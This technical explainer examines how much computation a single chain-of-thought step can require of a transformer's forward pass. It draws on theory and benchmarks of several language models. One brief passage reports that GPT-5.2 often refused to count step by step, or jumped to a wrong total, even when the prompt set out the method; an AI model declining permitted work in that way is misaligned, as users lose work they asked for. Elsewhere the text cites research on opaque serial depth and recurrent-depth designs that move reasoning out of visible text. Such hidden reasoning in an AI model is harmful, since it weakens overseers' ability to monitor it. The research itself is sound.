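# How hard can a single reasoning step be? Chain-of-thought steps that exceed one forward pass

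## What must a single reasoning step compute?

Many large language models, which are neural networks that continue text, now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) trained models to do this for sums and short computer programs, and since 2024 it has become the usual way to have language models solve hard problems. It works because nearly all of these models are transformers, and a transformer does a fixed amount of sequential computation for each piece of text it produces. Writing more text therefore lets the model do more computation in total, but not more at any one point. If a problem is split into steps and one step is still too large to do in one go, it doesn't help that the others are easy.

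### How a transformer writes

A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention part, which lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network, which then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one.

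A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, from bottom to top. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that current frontier models probably have around 100 layers. In the standard design, each layer runs once per pass, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a long calculation. Nye and colleagues thought this fixed number of layers partly explained why models did badly at algorithmic tasks, since a model that must answer at once cannot spend more computation on a harder question.

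The chosen token then joins the text, and the next pass reads it in at the bottom layer. Inside the network, information moves up to the next layer or rightward to a later position, but never down. A result that has reached layer 60 can feed layer 61 at any later position, but it cannot get back to layer 1 unless the model writes it out. In an ordinary transformer, a long sequential computation therefore has to pass through the written text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds its analysis on this fact.

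### Tokens and steps

A step in a chain of thought is the text that leads from one written intermediate result to the next. It often takes many tokens, and a step of thirty tokens gets thirty forward passes. Later passes can use attention to read the vectors stored from earlier positions, so work on a result can begin well before the token that states it.

This gives a step more computation than a single pass. If the thirty tokens are stock phrases with no partial results in them, the extra passes can do more work in parallel, such as looking up several facts at once. They cannot do a longer chain of work, because every hidden path runs upward through the layers or rightward to later tokens, and so crosses each layer at most once. Tokens that record partial results do lengthen the chain, because each one is fed back in at the first layer. The strict limit therefore applies to each token.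 However many tokens the step contains, the network must be able to get from the text already written to the next token within one stack of layers.

Earlier positions are also limited in what they can prepare. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Transmission* that the computation at a given position has no access to later tokens. Whatever it stores has to be useful for every possible continuation.

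### One sum, written in two directions

Addition shows how the computation needed to produce a single token can change while the task stays the same. The sum of 4,444 and 5,555 is 9,999, and the sum of 4,445 and 5,555 is 10,000. A model that writes the answer from left to right, one digit per token, has to start with 9 in the first case and 1 in the second, although the inputs differ only in the last digit of one number.

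The difficulty comes from carries. When the two digits in a column add up to nine, the column produces no carry of its own but passes on any carry from the right. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) measures difficulty by the length of the longest run of such columns. In 4,444 + 5,555, all four columns add up to nine, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units digits. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) gives a shorter example, 555 + 448 = 1003, in which a carry from the rightmost column has to reach the leftmost digit within one forward pass.

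Earlier positions can do some of this in advance. When the network reads the thousands digit of the second number, it can use attention to fetch the matching digit of the first number and store the column's sum at that position. It can do the same for the hundreds and tens. But it cannot determine the carries until it has read the units digit, which comes last, so it must compute them at that digit or at the equals sign, just before the answer is due.

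*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found a similar division of labour across layers. In small two-layer models, the first layer mostly added the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer then identified the positions that needed a carry, and the last feed-forward network added it. However, a network does not have to prepare ahead. In a small model that adds five-digit numbers, *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) located all the important calculations at 6 of the 18 token positions. Switching off attention at one of those positions mainly spoiled the answer digit the model was about to write.

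Now let the model write the sum of 4,445 and 5,555 from the right:

| Column | Input digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | none | 1 | 1 | none |

Adding two numbers from right to left takes three inputs per row, two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) contrasts this with writing the leading digit first, when that digit depends on every digit in both numbers.

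The model does not even need to write the carry down. If the digits in the previous column add up to ten or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to eight or less, there is none. If they add up to nine, the model can use the answer digit already written for that column. *The Confidence Shortcut* explains that a 0 there means there is a carry and a 9 means there is none. Nye and colleagues had their models write the carry anyway, so the next pass does not have to compute it.

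A chain of thought can work through numbers from right to left, then reverse the result so that it reads in the usual order. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes an addition prompt that instructs the model to split both numbers into digits, reverse the two lists, add and carry from one end, then reverse the result and join its digits into a number.

So the next token can be easy or hard for the same network to compute, even on the same sum, depending on the preceding text. Unlimited tokens remove the limit on total work, but they don't determine how the work is divided into steps, whether every task can be divided as neatly as addition, or what limit remains on each step.

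### Depth, bandwidth and training

A reasoning step can be too hard because it needs more operations in sequence than the layers can supply. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Addition, even when the answer is written from the left, doesn't require working out the carries one column at a time. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* describes an algorithm that first classifies each column as certain to carry, certain not to carry, or uncertain because its digits add up to nine. It then merges neighbouring columns in pairs. Each pair takes the left column's classification if that is certain, and the right column's if it isn't. Repeating this on the merged pairs settles four columns in two rounds and a thousand columns in ten.

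The number of steps people take in a procedure is therefore a poor guide to its serial depth, which is the length of the shortest chain of steps that any reasonable method allows. Some computations have no shortcut like the one for carries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time cannot be solved by a shallow circuit.

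They also put numbers on the depth of a pass, treating the network as a circuit of elementary operations and counting the longest path. Multiplying many pairs of numbers at once adds 1 to the count, because the multiplications happen side by side. Adding up *n* numbers adds about log₂ *n*, because the additions form a tree. For Google's Gemma 3 models this gives upper bounds between 4,490 (the version with 1 billion parameters) and 11,662 (27 billion). Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different counting rules and offer a rough formula for a standard transformer:

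depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of the vectors, *S* is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a made-up model with 100 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 100 × (56 + 17 + 17) = 9,000. Doubling the length of the text adds 100 to that total, while doubling the number of layers adds 9,000.

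These figures are loose upper bounds on how much reasoning a model can do in one forward pass. Most of the depth comes from adding up the entries of long vectors, so a depth of 9,000 does not mean that the model can take 9,000 steps of an argument in one pass. The number of layers is a better guide, and Sheffield and colleagues found that the two measures rise together across open models, with a few exceptions. Both have grown slowly in recent years, and developers have added sequential computation mostly through longer chains of thought.

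Several 2026 models run some of their layers more than once. In a looped transformer, the signal passes through a group of layers several times before moving on. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a four-layer network that runs layers 2 and 3 three times puts its data through eight layers of processing. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes two developers on such designs, Z.ai on its model GLM-5.4 and Thinking Machines Lab on Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for every token. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, adds that Z.ai released no benchmark scores for its model, so it is hard to judge how much the loop contributes. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes a similar method in part of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the depth of the company's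 current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping a fixed number of times raises the ceiling on depth by a modest factor but does not remove it. Designs that let the number of loops vary, or that feed hidden vectors back to the bottom layer in place of tokens, could raise it much further.

A shallow step can also fail because too much information has to reach one position. Schnabel and colleagues call the amount of information that a model can accurately move between positions its effective bandwidth. Their formal model cuts the input at an arbitrary point. The part after the cut may receive a short message summarising the part before it and a limited number of individual tokens from that earlier part. They then ask how large the message must be, and how many tokens are needed, for the answer to be correct wherever the cut falls.

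Picking out one item at a known place needs a single token from across the cut. To decide whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros, the message has to convey something like a running count, which needs more bits as the string grows. That task has almost no serial depth (a circuit with a majority gate does it in one operation), yet Schnabel and colleagues report that language models struggle with it. They hypothesize that effective bandwidth is small and does not grow with the input, and support this with the pattern of tasks that models pass and fail. The hypothesis fits the addition example reasonably well. When adding from the left, the first digit of the answer may depend on every column at once, while each pass from the right needs only a few digits from known places.

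A pass may have enough depth and bandwidth for a computation and still not perform it, because training adjusts the model's weights to predict text and does not search for the method a mathematician would call easiest. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), models learned to add four numbers between 0 and 999 and write the answer from right to left, the order that should make each digit easy. The higher digits nevertheless improved before the units, and under two position encodings the error on the units stayed high throughout training. In a variant with a different kind of attention, the units eventually became more accurate than the tens. A plausible reason the higher digits improved first is that a rough idea of the numbers' sizes narrows down the leading digits, whereas the units digit depends on the exact last digit of all four numbers.

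### Reliability

A model that has learned to compute a step may still occasionally get it wrong, which matters more as the chain gets longer. If each step is correct with probability 0.999, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a chain of a thousand steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.9999, the chain succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

Nye and colleagues argued that writing results down keeps small inaccuracies in the vectors from building up across passes, because each written token is a definite symbol. But later passes also rely on tokens that are wrong. Suppose a model adds 4,445 and 5,555 from the right, writes 0 for the units, and then misses the carry and writes 9 for the tens. The tens digits add up to nine and a 9 is written beneath them, so the text implies that no carry reaches the hundreds. The model therefore writes 9 for the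 hundreds and, by the same reasoning, 9 for the thousands. It gets 9,990 instead of 10,000 after a single mistake, because every later step was correct given the text already written.

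## Can every task be cut into steps that fit one forward pass?

In theory, any task that some computer program is guaranteed to solve can be cut into steps that fit one forward pass, as long as the model can write as much as it needs. The proofs have the model use its text to simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that works in tiny steps. They differ in how much the model writes at each step, which affects how much work each forward pass must do and how long the chain of thought gets.

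### What a single pass can compute

Theorists describe the limit of one pass by comparing transformers with circuits, which are simple gates wired together without loops. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, allow four kinds of gate: NOT, AND, OR and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

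Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from an earlier result that a transformer with no intermediate text can solve only problems in TC⁰. The number of layers stays the same as the input grows, and each layer mostly multiplies and adds short numbers. Majority gates take any number of inputs, so a circuit can add up a long list of such numbers at a fixed depth. (The serial-depth count given earlier built such sums from pairwise additions instead.)

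If some widely believed conjectures hold, TC⁰ leaves out fairly ordinary tasks. One is reachability, which means determining whether a path leads from one point to another through a network of one-way links. Another is simulating certain finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that read their input once, symbol by symbol.

The bound is loose for other tasks. Multiplying two numbers, finding a median and deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones are all in TC⁰, but *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang et al., 2025) points out that transformers have trouble with all three when they answer directly. The bound also applies only as input length grows without limit, so a large enough network could solve even reachability in one pass for inputs up to any fixed length.

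The TC⁰ limit applies to each token separately, so chain of thought can handle any task that divides into steps that are each in TC⁰. A single step of a Turing machine is well within TC⁰.

### Three steps of a binary counter

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. A head sits over one cell, and the machine is always in one of a fixed list of internal states. At each step, the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state. This is slow, but a Turing machine can run any algorithm an ordinary computer can. A problem is decidable if some Turing machine always stops with the right answer.

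A machine that counts in binary needs two states, "add" and "return". In the add state, if the head is on a 1, the machine writes 0, moves left and stays in the add state. If the head is on a 0, it writes 1, moves right and switches to the return state. In the return state, it moves right without changing any digits until it reaches the end mark #, then moves one cell left and switches back to the add state.

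Suppose the tape holds 01, the number one, with the head on the last digit. In the last column below, the letter just to the left of the head's cell gives the state, A for add or R for return. The tape starts as 0 A 1 #.

| Step | State | Digit read | New state, digit written, move | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add | 1 | add, 0, left | A 0 0 # |
| 2 | add | 0 | return, 1, right | 1 R 0 # |
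| 3 | return | 0 | return, 0, right | 1 0 R # |

After two steps the tape reads 10, which is two in binary, and the head has started back.

### Writing only the changes

In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the trace consists of the fourth column alone, with one token for each step of the machine. (Their machine has separate tapes for input, work and output, but one tape is enough to show the method.) To write the third token, the model has to retrieve three things:

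- The state, which is in the token just written: return.
- The head's position, which is the sum of all the moves so far. One move left and one move right put the head back on the last digit.
- The symbol in that cell, which is whatever the machine last wrote there. The head was last on this cell in step 1, when the machine wrote 0.

The original input has a 1 in that cell, so a model that read the symbol from the input would get the step wrong. The model should use the input only for cells the machine has not yet written to. Once it has the state and the symbol, a feed-forward network looks up the rule and produces the next token.

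Finding the position and the last write within one pass takes some ingenuity, because attention computes averages and not sums. Averaging the moves over *i* positions gives the head's position divided by *i*. As the text grows, the same cell would appear as a different number at each visit. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that centres a vector and rescales it to a fixed length. They represent cell *x* by the vector (*x*, 1, −*x*, −1). Dividing every entry by *i* makes no difference once the vector has been rescaled, so each cell keeps the same vector throughout. The similarity between the vectors for cells *q* and *k* is

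(*qk* + 1) / √((*q*² + 1)(*k*² + 1))

and it equals 1 only when *q* = *k*. Attention can then search for earlier steps at the same cell, with an extra term that favours the latest.

For cells 3 and 4 the similarity is 0.997. For cells 1,000 and 1,001 it is about half a trillionth below 1, a difference far too small for the 16-bit numbers many models use. The proof therefore assumes that arithmetic precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. It also assumes an idealised attention that gives all its weight to the highest score, however narrow the lead, and splits it equally among ties. Two smaller assumptions are that a position cannot attend to itself and that the network can normalise a chosen part of a vector. The model needs no built-in position labels because it can compute each token's position by spreading attention evenly and measuring the share that falls on the first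 token.

Precision does not have to grow. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction that uses low-precision numbers and the softmax attention found in real models, again with one token per machine step. Instead, the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. This growth is slow (the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20), but no single network of this design can handle computations of every length.

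Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out how much a model gains from traces of different lengths. If the trace grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight, and they could not name a reasoning problem it would help with. A trace proportional to the input's length lets the model simulate any finite automaton. If the trace can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the transformers they study can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation.

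### Writing out the whole tape

In the bandwidth model of Schnabel and colleagues, attention considers each earlier token separately, so it cannot pick the most recent of several matches and cannot look up the last write. Their Theorem 8 uses a longer trace (the last column of the table), in which the model writes out the entire tape again, including the state marker, after every machine step.

Every copy of the tape has the same length, so the model can find the matching place in the previous copy by counting back a fixed number of tokens. It usually repeats the symbol it finds there, because only the state marker and the symbols next to it can change from one copy to the next.

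Take the step from A 0 0 # to 1 R 0 #. To write the first symbol of the new copy, the model needs three earlier tokens: the one at the same place in the old copy, the one before that, and the old state marker, whose place shows where the head was. It also needs the symbol under the head. If that symbol lies before the bandwidth model's cut, a message of two bits is enough to convey it. The four possible messages are that the last state marker is followed by a 0, that it is followed by a 1, that it is the very last token before the cut, or that there is no marker before the cut. (The proof's tape holds only 0s and 1s, so the counter's end mark would have to be coded in those.)

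A bandwidth of 2 bits and 3 tokens is therefore enough for any decidable problem, at any input length. The proof puts no limit on numerical precision or on the calculations on either side of the cut. But it assumes that the model knows the exact position of every token, which Schnabel and colleagues acknowledge is a weak point of real transformers. It also fixes the length of the tape in advance, so longer inputs need a new layout, but not more bandwidth.

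Allowing unlimited calculation on both sides of the cut is too permissive, as *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) points out. A model can copy its whole input into the trace, and wherever the cut then falls, one side contains a complete copy and can solve the problem alone. Any problem with an input of *n* tokens, even one that no computer can solve, would then take only *n* + 1 tokens of reasoning. The paper therefore also requires that a model with the same small bandwidth be able to compute the message. Constant bandwidth is still enough for every decidable problem under this stricter rule, but the guaranteed trace length is now proportional to the number of machine steps times the larger of the number of tape cells and the input's length.

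The two constructions divide the same task differently. Suppose a machine takes a million steps on a tape of 10,000 cells. Recording only the changes takes about a million tokens, but each pass has to combine all the earlier moves and find the relevant write. Recording the whole tape after every step makes each pass little more than copying, but takes about ten billion tokens. Neither record would fit in a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of 256,000 tokens, the example size Kolaitis and Sengupta give.

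### How coarse can the steps be?

Most tasks don't need steps as fine as a Turing machine's. To check whether all *N* bits of a string are ones, a Turing machine has to visit every bit, but a transformer can do it without any intermediate steps, using one attention head that detects any zero. Lower bounds on chain-of-thought length show how much the steps for a task can be reduced.

Amiri and colleagues prove such bounds for hard-attention transformers, an idealised kind in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position. Their simplest case is parity, which asks whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. The obvious trace writes the parity so far after each bit, which takes *N* tokens for a string of *N* bits. They show that no trace can be shorter than this by more than a constant factor.

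Any part of the input can influence where a head attends. Amiri and colleagues therefore first show that one can set some of the input bits so that every vector in the network depends on at most *c* of the remaining bits, where *c* does not grow with the input. In a network with *L* layers of *H* heads, setting at most *c* × *H* × *L* × *T* more bits then fixes a whole trace of *T* tokens, including the answer. If *T* grew more slowly than the input length *N*, a long input would still have unset bits. But flipping any one of them would change the parity, so the answer could not have been fixed. The trace must therefore grow in proportion to the input.

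They apply the same method to three other tasks:

| Task | Trace must grow at least in proportion to | A trace that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of *N* bits | *N* | Parity after each bit, length *N* |
| Middle bit of the product of two *N*-bit numbers | *N* | Whole product by a Fourier method, about *N* log *N* |
| Median of *N* numbers | *N* | The smaller half in order, proportional to *N* |
| Reachability with *E* links between *V* points | *E* log *V* | Breadth-first search, proportional to *E* log *V* |

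The bound for reachability is also proportional to the input, since writing down each link takes about log *V* bits.

A bound of this kind does not rule out doing ten bits of parity per step, because *N*/10 is still proportional to *N*. In practice, Amiri and colleagues found a tighter limit. They trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits with traces that kept only every *k*-th running parity, and training succeeded only up to a *k* of about 3. On medians, leaving out every second number made some runs fail. They also tried replacing the written parities with a row of dots, which gives the model extra passes but no intermediate results. This did not help the models handle longer strings. Amiri and colleagues also prove that a hard-attention transformer computing parity would need the number of dots to grow faster than any fixed power of *N*.

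The theorems cover only worst-case inputs and hard attention, whereas real attention spreads its weight over many positions. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of transformers allows much shorter traces that training can also find. The choice of model matters. Parity is easy in the bandwidth model, because a single bit can record whether the count so far is odd or even. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that deciding whether ones outnumber zeros in that model needs a trace proportional to the input. They prove the same for reachability, and that result is more convincing because it holds under two quite different idealisations.

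Tomlinson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and found that the length of its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input on these tasks. Models did substantially worse when their reasoning budget was too small. Both findings fit the theory, but a model that goes through its input item by item would produce the same growth even if a shorter trace existed. Models often used far more tokens than the bounds require, so their traces could probably be shortened by a constant factor.

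Some tasks that are too hard for one pass need only a short trace, however long the input is. In pointer chasing, each item in a list links to another, and the task is to start at one item and follow the links a set number of times. Tomlinson and colleagues show that this task can exceed any fixed bandwidth in a single pass, but that the trace only has to grow with the number of links followed, not the length of the list.

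Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Deep Learning*, prove a bound on pointer chasing for state-space models, which carry a memory of fixed size forward instead of attending to all earlier tokens. They imagine two people who each know half the list and follow the chain by exchanging messages. For each reasoning token, the model's memory passes once from one person to the other, and the new token comes back. A theorem in communication complexity gives the least number of bits the two must exchange. For a list of *n* items and a one-layer model whose memory holds *d* numbers of *p* bits, the number of reasoning steps must grow at least in proportion to

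√(*n* log *n*) / (*dp*)

This bound is weak at realistic sizes. With 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, *dp* is 65,536. Even if the constant of proportionality were 1 (in the proof it is much smaller), the list would need about 160 million items before the formula required more than one step. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that adding a fixed number of layers would not remove the difficulty.

### Finding a usable decomposition

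Any decidable problem can be solved in steps that each fit one forward pass, so a step that is too hard can always be divided further, but the resulting trace may be far too long to use. Tomlinson and colleagues note that an ordinary computer can carry out a forward pass over *n* tokens in about *n*² operations, so a very short trace for a slow problem would give an impossibly fast algorithm. Some problems therefore need traces that grow as fast as any chosen power of the input's length. Under the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, these include the NP-hard problems, among them many scheduling and routing problems. For a particular problem that computers solve quickly, such as reachability, the argument gives almost no lower bound on trace length, because nobody has proved strong enough limits on how fast ordinary algorithms can be.

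A program can find any formal mathematical proof of up to 1,000 symbols by generating every string of that length or less and checking each one. Each step is simple, but the method is useless because there are too many steps for any computer to finish. A usable trace has to skip nearly all of those strings, so at some point the model must pick a promising direction, and that choice may be much harder than checking a line.

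The model also has to find a good decomposition. Merrill and Sabharwal choose their network's weights by hand, and they caution that this does not show that training would find similar ones. Schnabel and colleagues asked models without built-in reasoning to think in up to about 250 words on tasks that their theory classes as hard, which helped modestly and only on smaller inputs. With no such limit, OpenAI's o3 and, to a lesser extent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens. Unlike the other models, these two could write at length and had presumably been trained to reason, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of longer traces from that of better-chosen steps.

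## Which operations overload a single forward pass?

A chain of thought that simulates a Turing machine needs only a lookup or a copy at each step, but a model that reasons in a few hundred words has to take much larger steps. Whether a larger step fits in a single forward pass depends on the operation. A model can easily find one item in a long list in one pass, but it often can't count the items exactly.

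### Easy and hard problems

Schnabel and colleagues call their bandwidth model the bounded attention prefix oracle, which consists of three functions. The first reads only the prefix, the part of the input before the cut, and outputs an *a*-bit message. The second considers each prefix token separately, given the suffix after the cut, and marks the ones worth looking up. At most *b* of the marked tokens reach the third function, which computes the answer from them, the message and the suffix.

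If the second function marks more than *b* tokens, the answer must be right whichever *b* of them get through. A problem is easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, and hard if the bandwidth has to grow with the input. For two of the problems below, it has to grow with the vocabulary size, the number of different tokens that can occur.

| Problem | Question | Verdict | Bandwidth that is enough |
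|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Which item is at a given place? | Easy | 1 token |
| Equality | Are two strings identical? | Easy | 1 bit and 1 token |
| Disjointness | Do two sets have no member in common? | Easy | 1 bit and 1 token |
| Regular languages | Does a given finite automaton accept the string? | Easy | log₂ of the number of states, in bits |
| Majority | Are there more ones than zeros? | Hard | log₂ *n* bits for *n* items |
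| Reachability | Does a path lead from one point to another? | Hard | The whole prefix |
| Three-way matching | Do any two numbers in the list add up to zero with the last one? | Hard | The whole prefix |
| Unique | Which token occurs exactly once? | Hard as the vocabulary grows | 2 bits per vocabulary item |
| Set difference | Which token is in the first list but not the second? | Hard as the vocabulary grows | 1 bit per vocabulary item |

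The easy problems depend on a small part of the input or on a short summary of it. For example, a single mismatch is enough to show that two strings differ. Two-way matching, which asks whether any single number cancels the last one, is also easy, because attention can search for one particular value. Three-way matching asks whether any two numbers together cancel the last one, so whether a number is relevant depends on the other numbers in the list. One of the test lists contains 508, 567, −178, 382 and −240, and ends with −890. The answer is yes because 508 and 382 add up to 890.

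"Easy" and "hard" describe how the required bandwidth grows with input length, not how large it is. An 8-bit message can hold either the running count for a majority problem with 200 items or the state of a finite automaton with 256 states. Majority counts as hard because the count needs more bits as the input grows, while the automaton problem counts as easy because its requirement stays the same. The labels therefore predict failure at ordinary lengths only if real models have very small bandwidth, which the theory cannot establish.

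### Why majority is hard

All the hardness proofs use the same idea, which a nine-bit string can illustrate. The string is cut after the fourth bit, and only a two-bit message can cross the cut, with no attention. The first four bits can contain zero to four ones, which makes five cases. A two-bit message has only four possible values, so two of the cases must produce the same message.

Suppose the prefixes with one 1 and with two 1s share a message. If the remaining five bits contain three 1s, the totals are four and five out of nine, so the right answers are no and yes. The third function receives the same message and suffix for both strings, so it gives the same answer and gets one of them wrong.

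Attention could tell the prefixes apart by looking at a bit where they differ. To prevent this, the proof pads both prefixes with the same zeros and ones, placed where the second function looks. The answer must be right whichever *b* of the marked tokens get through, even if they are all padding. For majority, this argument works even if *b* grows almost as fast as the string.

Schnabel and colleagues also tried more realistic versions of their model, with several layers and attention that ranks tokens by a score. Majority, reachability and three-way matching remain hard in all of them. The extra layers help with some other tasks, such as repeatedly finding a token's most recent earlier occurrence and moving to the token after it.

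Yet a transformer can imitate the single majority gate that solves this problem. An attention head can attend equally to every position in the string to compute the fraction of ones, and the feed-forward network can then check whether that fraction is above one half. The bandwidth model leaves out such averages because it lets only whole tokens and the short message cross the cut.

The bandwidth hypothesis concerns how accurately trained models pass information on, so the hardness result doesn't rule out a transformer that can compute majority. Computing majority requires great accuracy. In a string of 201 bits, 101 ones make up 50.2 per cent and 100 ones make up 49.8 per cent. This gap shrinks as the string grows, and Schnabel and colleagues cite earlier work proving that the effect of any one token on attention tends towards zero in long inputs. They do not know what causes the low bandwidth,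 but they suggest it may be useful if passing on less detail helps a model generalise to new text.

### Testing the division on real models

In a 2025 study, Schnabel and colleagues tested 2024 versions of a larger and a smaller model each from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku) and Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash). The models answered directly, with 100 instances of each problem at each of four lengths, roughly 6, 50, 100 and 200.

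Most models did well on index, equality and two-way matching at every length. Accuracy on majority, reachability and three-way matching was low or fell quickly, and no model did better than guessing on these three tasks at length 200. The larger models were more accurate overall but also declined.

Some results did not match the theory. Models did poorly on disjointness, which is easy in theory, when each set was written as a string of bits. Schnabel and colleagues attribute this to difficulty matching positions, which their theoretical model assumes is not a problem. Performance dropped less on unique and set difference than on the other hard problems, possibly because a trained model's vocabulary is fixed, so only the list could be made longer in the test.

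Some of the test instances were about as hard as possible. In the majority problems, one value outnumbered the other by only about one item, so a model had to count exactly. The reachability problems contained two separate chains of linked points, each up to about a hundred points long, and the model had to decide whether two points were on the same chain. A model that followed one link per layer could run out of layers, so limited depth may explain these failures as much as limited bandwidth does.

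Two further tests used more natural material. In one, models read one-star and five-star hotel reviews and had to find the only negative review or decide whether most were positive. Schnabel and colleagues kept only reviews that another language model had classified correctly, so the difficulty was not in judging a single review. In the other, models read short Python programs that copied values from variable to variable along two chains, and had to determine whether one variable ended up as "a". The models were much more accurate at finding the negative review, which resembles index, than at the majority question or the variable tracking, which is a form of reachability.

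The study compared these models' short traces with o3's very long ones, so it could not separate the effect of trace length from that of training. A cleaner comparison would use one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

### The same model with and without a trace

Tomlinson and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and on, using 500 instances of majority, three-way matching and reachability at each of six sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning off, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, even at the lowest setting, it was nearly perfect. Finding the largest number in a list and comparing two strings, which are both easy in the version of the theory the researchers use, needed no reasoning. When the models did reason about those two tasks, they did not write more for longer inputs.

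The division between easy and hard problems thus also appeared in a newer model, at least for direct answers. This is better evidence for the bandwidth hypothesis than the original tests, because the model and its training are the same in both conditions. It still doesn't show whether bandwidth or depth makes reachability hard, or whether different training could teach a model to count 101 bits in one pass.

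A long trace was not always enough for high accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority problems with 101 items, or roughly 80 to 90 tokens per item, but its accuracy on the larger problems was only about 75 per cent.

Tomlinson and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning and asked it to reason in its visible answer, so they could control the length. On three-way matching, it often went through the list and wrote down the partner each number would need. For the list above, it would start by writing that 508 needs 382. Checking whether 382 is in the list is a two-way match, so a hard operation becomes a series of easy ones. With 200 words of reasoning, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on three-way matching and reachability at size 101, while 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

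Majority has an equally simple trace, which writes the running count after each item. GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step, or jumped straight to a wrong total, even when the prompt described the method. It solved these problems with its built-in reasoning on, so it can probably count item by item. A step may therefore be too hard only because the model didn't split it into smaller steps, even though it could have.

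### Composing functions

Hardness results exist for depth as well as bandwidth. A task requires depth when a model must apply several functions in sequence. For example, a text might list each person's employer and each employer's city, then ask which city a certain person's employer is in. The model has to find the employer before it can look up the city.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a transformer with one layer cannot always answer such questions correctly if

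*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log *n*

Here *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* the length of the vectors, *p* the number of bits per number and *n* the number of entries in each list. With 32 heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number, the left side is 66,048. With the logarithm in base 2, the right side exceeds that once each list has about 5,300 entries. Lists of that length fit in a modern context window, so this would be a practical limit if models had only one layer.

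Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to deeper networks. They consider *L* functions applied in sequence and a transformer with *L* layers. Their theorem guarantees failure whenever

*Hdp* ≤ *n*^(1/16^*L*)

where *n* is now the length of the text in tokens and *d* the length of the vectors in each head. (The original writes the exponent as 2^(−4*L*), which is the same number.) A second condition keeps *L* from growing faster than roughly log log *n*.

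Unlike the limits that follow from TC⁰, this result does not rest on an unproven conjecture. A transformer with just one more layer (*L* + 1) needs only small vectors for the same task, and so does a one-layer transformer that writes down each intermediate value.

The proof depends on the order of the text. The function applied last comes first, and the query comes at the end. When the network processes the first table, it cannot use the later text that determines which entry it will need. In a transformer whose positions can attend in both directions, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of *L*. As with the two ways of writing a sum, the demand on a pass depends partly on how the information is arranged in the text.

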